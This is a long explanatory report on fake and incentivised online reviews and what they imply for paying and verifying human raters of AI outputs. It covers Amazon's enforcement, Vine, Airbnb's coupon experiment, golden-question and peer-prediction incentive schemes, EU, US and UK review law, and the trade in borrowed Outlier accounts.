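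If sellers had bought reviews for one in twenty of a shop's products, a system that detected 80% of those products and wrongly flagged 16% of the others would be wrong about roughly four in five of the products it flagged. Some of those flags might be right after all, because the seller of a product that nobody saw in the Facebook groups could have bought reviews elsewhere. Even so, a flag is enough reason to investigate a seller, but not to ban one.

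A platform may not have a list of products known to have bought reviews on which to train a classifier. In a working-paper version of the study, He and colleagues therefore used software to sort about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups without using data on which ones had bought reviews. Two groups, with 3.3% of the products, contained 74% of those that the trained classifier identified as having bought reviews. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods relied heavily on shared reviewers and so were bound to agree to some extent.

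The method would need changes before it could work on AI ratings. Shoppers choose what to review, so an unusual overlap between two products' reviewers can be a sign of coordination. But a site like Arena selects the models each visitor compares, so honest strangers will have judged many of the same ones. The site would have to look instead for groups of accounts that keep giving the same verdicts.

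*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to detect these campaigns from public data alone. The method identified 92.2% of the recruited reviewers known from independent observation. Of the 100 review bursts it ranked most suspicious, 87 were for products that also appeared in Facebook recruitment campaigns.

The method placed about one in eight verified five-star Amazon reviews from 2023 in a pattern that strongly suggested organised recruitment, compared with nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, verified or not. The badge may therefore still keep out some organised faking, though far from all of it. A review in this pattern isn't necessarily false, since an ordinary customer may happen to buy the same things as a group of recruits.

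Amazon, by contrast, says that over 99% of the products its customers view have only authentic reviews. The two figures count different things (products viewed and individual reviews), so they don't strictly contradict each other. But Amazon's figure can account only for the false reviews it knows about. Amazon argues that outside critics have to guess because they lack its private data. A sudden burst of reviews, for example, may simply follow an advertising campaign. That is a fair objection to judging a product by one burst, but a weaker objection to a method that found most of the known recruits.

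### Amazon's defences and lawsuits

Amazon's detection software checks reviews before they appear, and human investigators examine the doubtful cases. The investigators may also inspect products in Amazon's warehouses for leaflets that offer customers a reward for a review. Amazon does allow free products in its own Vine programme, where reviews get a separate badge.

Amazon (2024) says it blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022 and more than 250 million in 2023. Amazon reports over 275 million for 2024 and gives no figure more precise than "hundreds of millions" for 2025. These counts don't show how many fake reviews got through, and a rising total could mean better detection or more attempts.

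Amazon also sues brokers, which connect sellers with reviewers or post the reviews themselves. Its case against Tahoevine concerned a network of more than 20 websites. According to Amazon, sellers paid the operators to list their products, and reviewers received a full refund for a five-star review. Another broker, PMNLWeb, told reviewers which keywords to search for so that the purchase would look natural.

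Amazon accused three other brokers, Littlesmm, MangoCity and Reddit Marketing Pro, of posting reviews from customer accounts they controlled instead of using outside reviewers. Reddit Marketing Pro charged $99 for five reviews and $6,999 for 500, or about $20 and $14 each. All three also offered negative reviews, so there is still demand for attacks on competitors despite their higher cost.

Lawsuits can give Amazon evidence that its order records lack. The broker and the payment company have records of the refund, and Amazon says it uses subpoenas to trace broker networks, including payment providers. When Amazon sued the operators of the website Kjero in Austria, they had to disclose every fake review they had arranged in its German shop. Amazon can use that list to identify paid reviews without having to infer the payment from how a review looks.

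Courts in China sentenced two brokers to two and a half years in prison and another to two years, after Amazon referred them to the authorities. In 2024 a court in Milan shut down Realreviews.it and permanently banned its operator from similar work. In 2025 Amazon and Tripadvisor jointly sued the operators of another Italian site, Comprarerecensioni.it, which they accuse of reimbursing customers for five-star reviews.

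Amazon says its legal action led more than 40 brokers and related websites to stop this activity in 2024. It reports that its lawsuits closed more than 100 websites in 2025, but that total includes sites involved in other scams aimed at its customers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Brokers have also started manipulating other signals that shoppers use. Amazon filed lawsuits in 2024 that accused two businesses of selling "Helpful" votes, which push a review higher up the product page (Amazon, 2024). One of them also reported negative reviews to Amazon to try to get them removed.

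Britain's competition authority opened an investigation into the problem in May 2020, but the trade remains easy to find. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), published in October by the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers openly using Facebook and other large platforms to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews.

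## Openly paid reviewers and paid AI raters

The sellers in the Facebook groups hid their payments because they were buying five-star reviews, which Amazon forbids. Most people who rate AI outputs are also paid, but openly. Several retail platforms have openly rewarded reviewers too, and their results help show which payments distort ratings.

### Amazon Vine

Amazon's Vine programme, which began in 2007, gives free products to reviewers it invites. Amazon says it selects these "Vine Voices" for how insightful their earlier reviews were, and offers products to those who have bought similar things. The Voices then choose what to try.

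A seller can enrol a product that has fewer than 30 reviews and offer up to 30 units of it. Enrolment is free for one or two units, $75 for three to ten, and $200 for more. Amazon collects the fee only after the first review appears, and the fee is the same whether the review is good or bad.

Amazon also keeps sellers and Voices apart. It ships the goods from its own warehouses and tells sellers that these orders will show a price of $0 and no customer name. Amazon's seller terms (2020) forbid sellers to contact Voices or try to influence them. If a Voice writes to a seller about anything except ordinary customer support, the seller must end the conversation and report it. Each review carries its own badge, which reads "Vine Customer Review of Free Product".

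Voices are paid in kind, although the same page describes them as "not paid". They keep the goods and, in the United States, owe income tax on them.

Vine costs a seller about as much as secret refunds do. For the $25 product that costs $15 to make, thirty units cost the seller $450, and the fee brings the total to $650, or about $22 per review if every Voice writes one (before delivery charges). A secretly refunded review of the same product cost between $19 and $26. The advantage of secret refunds for sellers in the Facebook groups was a guaranteed five stars and a recorded sale. Many couldn't have used Vine anyway under its present rules, since the average product in the groups already had 183 reviews.

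Amazon knows that a Voice received the product, which is good evidence of exposure but much weaker evidence of attention. Amazon says on a help page that Voices should use a product before reviewing it, but that the company doesn't verify that they do.

Voices also have a reason to review things they don't much want. Lounge Toritaro's *Amazon Vineゴールド半年レポート* (2026), a blog post by a Japanese member, describes the conditions for staying in the upper "Gold" tier, which has no price limit on the goods. A member must review at least 80 products in six months and at least 90% of those ordered, and Amazon also considers a score for how insightful the reviews are. Halfway through the period, the blogger had run out of things to want, switched to household consumables and spare equipment, and reached 80 with less than two weeks left. The insightfulness score stayed at the top grade throughout, so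 the quota may not have harmed these reviews, but it clearly affected which products the blogger reviewed.

### Gratitude

None of these rules requires a favourable review, but someone who receives a gift may still feel obliged to write one. *An Empirical Study of Free Product Sampling and Rating Bias* estimates that a product's rating rose by 1.1% when sellers on Taobao, a large Chinese online marketplace, gave out free samples, which is about 0.05 stars for a product with 4.5 stars. The study attributes the increase to customers returning a favour.

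Pu, Kwark and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-reduction or reciprocity?*, looked for a similar effect in Vine. They studied the ratings that Amazon's most experienced reviewers gave between 2007 and 2009 to products they had *bought*, and compared reviewers who joined Vine with similar reviewers who didn't. After joining, members rated their purchases 0.093 stars higher on average, an increase of 2.25%.

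Members' ratings of their purchases rose only in the product categories where Vine offered samples, and they rose more for members who had received more samples from that category. This makes gratitude to Amazon an unlikely explanation, because gratitude should have raised their ratings of everything they bought there. Pu and colleagues conclude that the samples taught members about a type of product, so they chose better when they spent their own money.

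This result is reassuring about gratitude to the platform, but the study didn't measure how Voices rated the free products themselves, so we don't know whether those ratings are too kind. Pu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cabral and Li in which a seller's cash rebate made negative feedback less likely. In October 2016 Amazon banned sellers from running their own free-sample schemes and encouraged reviewers to join Vine instead. That policy makes sense if people are kinder to a seller who gives them something than to a platform that does.

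### Rewards on Taobao and coupons on Airbnb

Taobao let sellers choose a product and offer buyers a reward for feedback on it, but Taobao controlled what the reward was for. Buyers earned it by writing something informative, whether or not it was favourable.

Only a seller who is confident in a product will pay for reviews that might be hostile, so shoppers can learn something about the product from the offer before any review appears. Suppose a seller pays $1 each for 20 honest reviews of a new kettle. If the kettle is good, the reviews might bring in 50 more customers at $2 profit each, a return of $100 on $20. If it is bad, the seller pays $20 to drive customers away. If the seller paid only for five-star reviews, the offer would benefit the seller of a bad kettle too, and shoppers could conclude nothing from it.

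Li, Tadelis and Zhou tested this reasoning on data from Taobao in *Buying reputation as a signal of quality* (2020). Sellers did tend to offer rewards on high-quality products, especially ones without established feedback, and the rewards increased sales by 36%. By contrast, when sellers on Amazon secretly paid for five-star reviews, their products later received more one-star reviews.

Airbnb, the holiday-rental site, tried paying for reviews itself. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analysed an experiment that the company ran from April 2014 to May 2016 on about 655,000 listings that had received a booking but no reviews. If a guest hadn't posted a review eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for writing a review, whatever rating the guest gave.

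The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon didn't change what other guests wrote, the extra reviews must have averaged about 4.3 stars. About 11% of them gave three stars, compared with 6% of reviews in the control group. The coupon therefore brought in some of the lukewarm opinions that unpaid reviews tend to miss. Reviewers in the coupon group had given five stars on earlier trips about as often as those in the control group, so they weren't naturally harsher.

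However, Fradkin and Holtz found that when a coupon review and an ordinary review gave the same number of stars, the coupon review tended to follow a worse stay. Guests who had complained to Airbnb were still less likely than others to leave a review, even when offered $25. The payment reduced the bias from people staying silent but didn't remove it.

The extra reviews had no detectable effect on nights sold or revenue. Listings in the coupon group got about 1% more bookings over the next 120 days, but the stays were shorter. One reason is that most listings soon got a review anyway, and the coupon brought the typical first review forward by only six days. Airbnb also showed a star rating only after three reviews and rounded it to the nearest half star, so a single frank rating could hardly change it. Buying more ratings for an AI model that already has thousands would probably have just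 as little effect.

### What the reward depends on

| Scheme | Who supplies the reward | How the reviewer earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds through Facebook groups | The seller, secretly | Posting five stars |
| Amazon Vine | The seller, through Amazon | Reviewing most of the goods, insightfully |
| Taobao's rewards | The seller, openly | Writing informative feedback |
| Airbnb's coupons | The platform | Posting any review |

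The last column matters more here than secrecy. Rewarding a particular verdict biases every rating in the same direction, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias. Rewarding any rating, whatever the verdict, gives raters no reason to favour one side, but it also doesn't encourage them to think hard. Vine and Taobao try to reward effort, so they need a way to measure it.

Most AI raters are supposed to earn the same whichever reply they choose, but their pay can unintentionally come to depend on their choices. If a data company drops workers whose choices look unusual, those who want to keep getting work will learn to make the usual choice.

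### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the AI developer) wants accurate labels but can't see how much effort the agent (the worker) puts into them. Reading two long answers and checking their facts might take twenty minutes, while clicking on one at random takes a second, and both produce the same kind of record.

The developer can't easily judge the worker by the finished AI model either. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) that training mixes data from many people and from other AI models, so nobody can trace a weakness back to one careless worker. They propose mixing golden questions, which are tasks with known answers, in with the real tasks.

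Their model describes a worker's effort by a number θ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the worker judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful rater would pick reply A with probability p, this worker picks it with probability

θp + (1 − θ)/2

The developer estimates θ from the worker's answers to n golden questions. Every worker receives a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a set threshold. The developer chooses the threshold and the two payments so that the job is worth taking and the worker's most profitable level of effort is the one the developer wants.

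Suppose a careful rater gets 90% of golden questions right and a guesser gets 50%, and the developer wants no more than a 5% chance of failing the careful rater and no more than a 5% chance of passing the guesser. Thirteen questions with a pass mark of ten are enough. The careful rater then fails about 3.4% of the time, and the guesser passes about 4.6% of the time.

Raters who guess every answer are the easiest to catch, though. Someone who reads half the tasks and guesses the rest gets about 70% right and passes this test 42% of the time. To separate that person from the careful rater roughly as reliably as it separates a total guesser, the developer needs about 40 questions and a pass mark of 33. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar number, from a few tens of questions up to a hundred.

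Suppose that careful work on a batch of tasks costs the worker $20 in effort, that guessing on a share of the tasks cuts this cost by the same share, and that passing the 13-question test earns a $22 bonus.

| What the worker does | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus | Cost of effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every task carefully | 97% | $21.25 | $20 | $1.25 |
| Guesses on one task in ten | 90% | $19.87 | $18 | $1.87 |
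| Guesses on every task | 5% | $1.01 | $0 | $1.01 |

The bonus makes careful work pay better than guessing on every task, but guessing on a few tasks pays better still. Adding more golden questions won't fix this alone. With 1,000 of them and a pass mark of 80%, a worker could guess on 15% of the tasks and still pass almost every time. The developer has to raise the pass mark close to the standard it wants, and then whether a good worker passes again depends on luck. Workers who dislike risk will expect higher pay in return.

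According to the paper's main theorem, when the worker adjusts to the test, the developer's loss from not seeing effort falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 makes the loss about 2.4 times smaller. Liu and colleagues prove that no choice of pass mark and bonus can guarantee a faster rate across all the cases their assumptions allow. In an ordinary statistical test, by contrast, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of questions, so if 25 questions reduced it to a tenth, 100 would reduce it to a ten-thousandth.

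### Choosing the questions

According to Liu and colleagues, golden questions need nearly certain answers and need to look like the rest of the work. The less certain the answers are, the more questions the developer needs to tell careful raters from guessers. It needs more than 60 if careful raters agree with the official answer only 70% of the time, and about 270 if they agree 60% of the time.

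Test questions must look ordinary because workers who can spot a test will be careful only during the test. Reusing a small set is risky because workers can compare notes and learn to recognise repeated questions.

Liu and colleagues found suitable questions cheaply by using an existing reward model and keeping the pairs of replies where its prediction was furthest from an even split. In most of the six sets of human preference data they checked, the model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. They suggest that human experts then review the selected questions, which seems wise because a reward model can be confidently wrong. Without that review, the developer would be testing new raters on how well they agree with a model trained on earlier raters.

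The researchers then tried the questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Some were golden questions chosen in this way, and others were a common type of survey check, an instruction to select the first option. The researchers split the raters into those who got every test question right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the ordinary tasks. The difference was larger with the golden questions, so they were better at identifying good raters. This is useful evidence about sorting people, but the sample was small, and the result doesn't establish that a bonus would make a careless rater work harder.

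If golden questions must have certain answers, they can also fail to catch careless raters. When one reply is clearly better, a quick skim is often enough to see it, so a rater who skims everything could pass the golden questions and still do poor work on the close comparisons, where the developer most needs a careful reader.

### Questions without a right answer

Many comparisons have no correct answer. Two people who both read carefully may disagree because one wants a short reply and the other wants a detailed one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they restrict golden questions to clear cases.

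Paying raters when they agree with the majority gives those in the minority a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the short reply. A rater who prefers the long one will match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time by saying so, but 70% of the time by claiming to prefer the short one. If two-thirds of the minority do this, the short reply's share rises from 70% to 90%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two replies' scores grows from 0.85 to 2.20, and the developer will train its model on data that exaggerate the raters' agreement.

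Rewarding agreement is reasonable if raters are only applying the developer's written standard, but if they are supposed to represent the public, it removes the information the developer was paying for.

Peer prediction is an attempt to reward honest opinions without knowing the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out the idea in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), a paper on online ratings of products and sellers. The method scores each report by how well it predicts another rater's report, and adjusts for how common each answer is.

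A simple version pays more for matching on a rare answer. Suppose 80% of raters normally call a reply good and 20% call it bad. A match on "good" pays 1/0.8, or $1.25, and a match on "bad" pays 1/0.2, or $5. A rater reads a reply and finds it bad. That is some evidence that others will too, so she raises her estimate that a colleague will say "bad" from 20% to, say, 40%. Under plain majority pay she should still say "good", because she thinks a colleague is 60% likely to say it. Here, she earns more by answering honestly, since "bad" earns her $2 on average and "good" only $0.75.

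The best-known weakness is that this works only if the other raters are honest. If all the raters agree to say "bad" every time, they each collect $5 without reading anything.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a way to stop raters from benefiting by always giving the same answer. Two raters' score is how often they agree on the same task minus how often their answers match on unrelated tasks. Raters who always give the same answer match 100% of the time on both, so they score zero. Suppose two careful raters each identify the better reply 80% of the time, and that reply is equally likely to appear first or second. They agree on 68% of shared tasks and match on 50% of unrelated ones, so they score 0.18.

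But raters could also agree to pick the longer reply. Their answers would then match on every shared task and on half of the unrelated ones, for a score of 0.5, almost three times the score for careful reading. They wouldn't need to conspire, because length is an obvious choice that bored people could each make separately. Asking the same language model for the answer would work just as well.

The method also doesn't protect raters who know their tastes are unusual. In the earlier example, an honest rater who always prefers the long reply matches a random colleague's answers on 30% of shared tasks and 50% of unrelated ones, so the score is −0.2. Pretending to share the majority's taste would raise it to +0.2. For comparisons that are a matter of taste, a developer would probably do better to pay the same for either answer and use golden questions only to catch raters who aren't reading.

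## What the law requires of a review called verified

A seller who secretly refunds buyers for five-star reviews breaks Amazon's rules. The seller also breaks laws specific to reviews in Britain and the United States, and in the European Union if the review is false. None of these laws requires a shop to have a verified-purchase badge, but they affect what a shop may claim about its reviewers and who must check the claim.

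### The European Union

*Directive (EU) 2019/2161* added provisions on reviews to the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices. Member states have had to apply these provisions through their national laws since May 2022.

A trader that shows reviews to consumers must tell them whether it makes sure that the reviewers used or bought the product, and if so, how. A trader that doesn't check can comply by saying so. If it claims that its reviews come from real customers, it must have taken "reasonable and proportionate steps" to check. Making the claim without taking those steps is on a list of practices that are always illegal, as is submitting or commissioning false reviews to promote a product.

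The directive's preamble mentions asking reviewers for information that shows they used or bought the product. According to Mondaq's legal summary *The Omnibus Directive*, a large platform with a high risk of fraud must do more than a small trader, but no trader should make the checks so difficult that real customers give up.

The "used or purchased" test is wider than Amazon's badge, since someone who uses a kettle they received as a present counts as a real customer. But it has the same gap as the badge, because a recruit who gets a secret refund is still a buyer. The authorities would have to rely on the ban on false reviews, which is harder to apply if the recruit likes the product. The preamble expects sites to tell consumers about sponsored reviews, but a site can't disclose a refund it doesn't know about.

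### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main American consumer-protection agency, and its rule on reviews has been in full effect since October 2024. The rule, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what they experienced. A business also may not buy such a review of its own products if it knew or should have known that the review was false.

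A separate section of the rule bans offering anything of value for a review that expresses a particular sentiment, positive or negative, even if the seller only implies the condition. The ban applies even when the reviewer meant what they wrote. This American section protects the reviewer's disinterest, while the European rule on checking protects the claim of exposure. The ban covers the refunds in the Facebook groups but not Airbnb's coupons, which guests earned whatever rating they gave.

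The rule doesn't require platforms to verify anyone. A website that merely hosts reviews isn't responsible under the rule for false ones that sellers arrange. But a platform that lied about its own checks could still break the older, general ban on deceptive practices. The FTC explains in its questions and answers that shoppers can't sue under the rule.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires the most of platforms. Its ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025, and the regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, published official guidance on the ban in *Fake reviews* (2025).

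The Act bans reviews that don't reflect a genuine experience. It also bans reviews that hide that they were commissioned, so an honest review is illegal if the reviewer conceals a payment. The guidance lists asking people to buy a product and reimbursing them after a positive review as a banned practice. A trader may still reward honest reviews if readers can see that there was a reward. A British site running Airbnb's coupon experiment today would probably have to label the extra reviews.

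Anyone who publishes reviews in the course of business must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out banned reviews and remove any that get through. The CMA expects every publisher to have a public policy and to assess its risks. If there is a real risk, the publisher must also look for suspicious reviews, investigate them and punish those responsible. A publisher with a small budget must still take some steps.

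The publisher must also correct its average ratings. Suppose a product has 100 reviews averaging 4.1 stars, but 40 of them are fake five-star reviews. The other 60 average 3.5, so the site must show 3.5 once it has removed the fakes. The same applies to review counts, rankings and AI-generated summaries.

The guidance suggests that a site might accept reviews only from people it can verify have used, or tried to use, the product. But the site shouldn't turn users away merely because they didn't buy the product themselves. A shop that accepted reviews only from people who ordered from it would exclude someone who received the product as a gift.

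| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a site must do about false reviews | Tell consumers whether and how it checks, and really check if it claims its reviewers are customers | Nothing specific, if it only hosts them | Take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them |
| Who is liable | Sellers and sites that break these rules | Businesses that write, sell or knowingly buy false reviews, or pay for a particular verdict | Sellers, professional reviewers, brokers and sites |
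| Maximum penalty | Set by each country, but at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned for coordinated cross-border cases, or €2 million if the turnover is unknown | $53,088 per violation | 10% of worldwide turnover |

The American maximum penalty is the same in 2026 as in 2025 because the White House budget office cancelled the usual increase in its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Penalties can still add up quickly, even though the maximum sounds small next to a percentage of turnover. If a court counted each review as a violation, a broker that sold 500 false reviews for $6,999, the price Amazon says one broker charged, could in theory face a penalty of $26.5 million.

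### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The British regulator got its best-known results under the older law, which did not let it fine companies itself. Google promised in January 2025 to improve its handling of fake reviews, and Amazon made similar promises in June, almost four years after the CMA opened the case. Amazon's *Undertaking to the Competition and Markets Authority* is voluntary and is not an admission of wrongdoing.

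Amazon's undertaking to the CMA covers reviews that someone paid for and reviews from fake or hijacked accounts. It also covers "catalogue abuse", in which a seller moves a popular product's reviews onto a different product, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Amazon commits to CMA to tackle fake reviews*. A verified-purchase badge doesn't protect against catalogue abuse, because the reviewers did buy something, just not the product on the page. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority accepts Amazon’s commitments to tackle fake reviews* says that Amazon also accepted performance targets for finding and removing abuse, and agreed to make suspicious reviews less visible and adjust their weight. Giving a doubtful review less weight is useful when a platform can't prove that the reviewer was paid, and an AI developer could do the same with a doubtful rater's ratings.

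The CMA also looked at more than 100 businesses that publish reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 of them. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, reports that 90% made changes in response. This is encouraging, but the figure does not measure whether fake reviews became less common.

In March 2026 the CMA opened its first formal cases about reviews under the new Act, investigating five companies. Mondaq's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews* describes most of the suspicions. The car-sales site Autotrader may have left out one-star reviews that the review company Feefo had moderated. The funeral company Dignity may have asked staff to praise its crematoria, and the food company Pasta Evangelists may have offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps. The CMA was also investigating Just Eat, a delivery platform. All five cases were still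 open in October, when Cochrane (2026) reviewed the regulator's work in *Direct consumer enforcement*. The CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April, but for other practices.

The FTC began with ten warning letters in December 2025. In April 2026 it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and offering free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The settlement includes a $4 million judgment, but once the company and its owners have paid $750,000, the FTC will suspend the rest because they can't afford it. The case also concerned the company's health claims, so the judgment wasn't only for the reviews.

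In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a home-repair business. According to the FTC, the business created thousands of online listings for local companies that didn't exist and posted five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ continue focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* notes that the government is asking for civil penalties.

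In *How to make online reviews more reliable* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC was still calling for better enforcement of the existing EU rules.

The allegations in these cases are about invented customers, insiders, hidden rewards and missing bad reviews. They don't settle how much checking a site must do before it calls a review "verified", the question that would matter most for a rater certificate.

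### Is a vote on a chatbot ranking a review?

Someone choosing between two chatbot subscriptions might look at Arena's ranking much as they would at star ratings. All three regimes cover digital services as well as goods, but it is less clear whether they cover the votes behind a ranking.

Under the American rule, a consumer review is a consumer's evaluation of a product, service or business that appears on a site for receiving and displaying such evaluations. A rating counts even without text, so a vote's lack of text doesn't rule it out. But Arena's visitors compare two unnamed replies, and the public sees a score calculated from many votes. Arena has released some individual votes as research data, but that isn't obviously the same as displaying them as reviews. A court could easily decide that the rule doesn't apply. A developer that bought votes and then advertised its high rank to consumers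 would still risk breaking the general ban on deception.

The British definition is much broader. A review can concern anything relevant to a consumer's decision about a product, its author doesn't have to be a consumer, and a thumbs-up can count as a review. The Act also covers information derived from reviews, and the CMA gives rankings as an example.

In ordinary language, a blind wine tasting still produces opinions of wines, so the objection that Arena's voters don't know which product they are judging seems weak to me.

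A better objection is that voters rate one reply to one prompt, not the whole product. The guidance doesn't mention chatbot rankings. The CMA (2026) confirmed in November, when Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain, that consumer law applies to AI products, but its statement covers how companies treat their customers, not who votes.

If votes count as reviews, a developer that secretly paid people to vote for its model would break British law, and the ranking site would have to take steps against it. The CMA expects more from sites where a high rating is valuable enough to make cheating tempting, as it is on AI ranking sites.

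The European directive doesn't define "consumer review", so it's also unclear whether the directive covers votes on AI outputs. If it did, a ranking site would have to explain whether and how it knows that voters used the models, which it could easily do from its logs. It would only have to describe how it checks that voters were shown the replies, and wouldn't have to say whether they had read them.

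### Ratings that nobody publishes

American, British and European review laws don't cover most preference data because consumers never see it. The American definition of a review requires publication, and the British ban on submitting fake reviews covers only reviews meant for publication. The European duty applies to traders that give consumers access to reviews. A contractor who picks replies at random for a developer's private dataset may be breaking a contract but isn't posting a fake review under these laws.

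This changes if the developer uses the results in its advertising. Suppose it tells the public that doctors preferred its chatbot in 70% of comparisons, when most of the raters weren't doctors. The individual ratings still aren't reviews, but the advertisement misleads consumers, and general consumer law in all three places prohibits that.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers private training data. Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage their data properly, including how they annotate and label it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article doesn't require developers to verify raters' identities or qualifications, though a developer would find it hard to defend medical labels without knowing who made them.

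High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or mark exams, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. If a company trains a recruitment tool on recruiters' choices between candidates, Article 10 covers how it collected those choices. Training a general chatbot on human preferences doesn't by itself make it high-risk.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so whether Article 10 applies to any system in December 2026 depends on that amendment. The article doesn't cover ordinary chatbots under either timetable.

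Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, have had a separate duty to keep technical documents on where their training data came from and how they selected it, and to give these to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Neither duty lets the public check an individual rater's credentials.

### Shoppers and business customers

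A false badge misleads thousands of shoppers who each lose a little. Someone who spends $25 on a bad lamp won't hire a lawyer or inspect the shop's order records, so it makes sense for a regulator to act for all of them. A data company that exaggerates its raters' qualifications misleads a single customer, which may have paid $500,000. That customer can write the qualifications into the contract, audit the company's records, test the raters with questions whose answers are already known, and refuse to pay for bad work. Audits have limits, though, because identity checks on raters have led to data-protection complaints.

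Under British guidance, a shop that displays ratings collected by another company must examine that company's checks and have reasonable grounds to trust them. If it can't, it may have to do more checking itself. An AI developer that buys ratings could adopt the same standard voluntarily, and its contract could require the data company to apply it to subcontractors.

The people who use the finished AI model aren't party to that contract. If unqualified raters reward a medical chatbot for convincing but wrong answers, patients may suffer, yet they have no right to see the data company's records. The developer has a commercial reason to prevent this only if customers notice the mistakes, and they may well miss them because the chatbot was trained to sound convincing.

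## Identity checks and borrowed accounts at Outlier

Outlier is a website that pays freelancers to write prompts, rank chatbots' answers and correct models' mistakes. It belongs to Scale AI, an American data company whose customers have included Meta, OpenAI and Google. More than 900,000 people work there, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), an announcement by the European privacy group noyb. A developer that buys the ratings never meets the workers, so it depends on Scale to know who they are.

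### From a phone number to a face scan

Under Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023, updated July 2024), a new worker might supply a name, phone number and postal address, but Outlier asked for government ID only "in certain instances". It could then tell customers that it had confirmed a worker's identity before the work began. This is similar to a verified badge, except that only customers learn of it.

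Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier, allows Scale and Persona, a company that verifies identities, to collect selfies, pictures of the worker's ID, and video or audio recordings at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". They may use the recordings to measure the worker's face or check their skills. Scale can keep this data for up to two years after the worker last uses the service. It also collects tax documents through the company that handles payments. EBIT, whose workers take tasks on Outlier, says on a help page that the ID check became necessary because people had misused accounts while hiding their location.

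Handshake AI, which also recruits people for AI-training work, has an account-sharing policy that requires the verified account holder to do all the work personally. The company may check qualifications and location as well as identity, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose projects, payment or the account. Its help page *Identity Verification* describes the Persona check of ID and selfie as a one-time requirement before the first project, with a background check for some projects. The policy allows for later checks, but Scale's wording suggests that repeated checks are routine.

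A passport that matches a selfie is good evidence of a person's identity on the day of the check. Another selfie a month later is some evidence that the same person is still using the account, but only at the moment it is taken. The company could also look for people with several accounts if it compared faces and documents across all of them. These checks would not show whether raters read the answers before choosing one.

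### The market in verified accounts

Reporters for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems, went undercover to learn who works behind these accounts. The organisation's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people advertise accounts that have already passed the sign-up checks. Most of the offers were for Outlier accounts, but some were for accounts at other companies, including Prolific, which recruits "verified participants".

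The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, posing as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number and residence permit. "Felix", a man with a Kenyan number, offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and use it himself. He said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. The reporters stopped when the application asked for photo ID, after a code had been sent to the Spanish phone. They showed that people look for residents willing to lend their identity, but they didn't test whether Felix could have got the account past the remaining checks.

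Bartolome also tried to buy an account, but the sale was a scam. "Rehan" offered one for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. After receiving the money, he asked for another $30 for a tool that would supposedly keep the account from being detected, and then for $50 more. Bartolome paid the $30 but not the $50, and never received an account.

A scam like this is evidence that people want to buy accounts, since it depends on willing buyers. But it's poor evidence of how many real accounts are for sale or what they cost. Dishonest sellers also give Outlier some accidental protection by raising the average cost of a working account. If half the sellers keep the money and deliver nothing, a buyer who pays $100 each time will spend an average of $200 per working account.

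Renting an account avoids part of this problem, because the owner and the hidden worker can split the wages as they come in. To test this market, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account owner, and advertised for someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya replied. One, "Victor", said the owner of a Canadian account was giving him 50%. Another, "Jonathan", said he had worked on an Italian account, and sent pictures with dates and project names.

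A third man, "Mugo", said he managed a team of workers but had no accounts left for them, because Outlier had blocked 40 and he couldn't work out how it had found them. He also claimed to be a project leader at Remotasks, Scale's other platform for this work, which AlgorithmWatch thought unlikely because Remotasks had left Kenya in March 2024. His figure of 40 is also hard to check. If it is right, Outlier's sign-up checks presumably failed to stop those accounts, but something in its later monitoring caught them.

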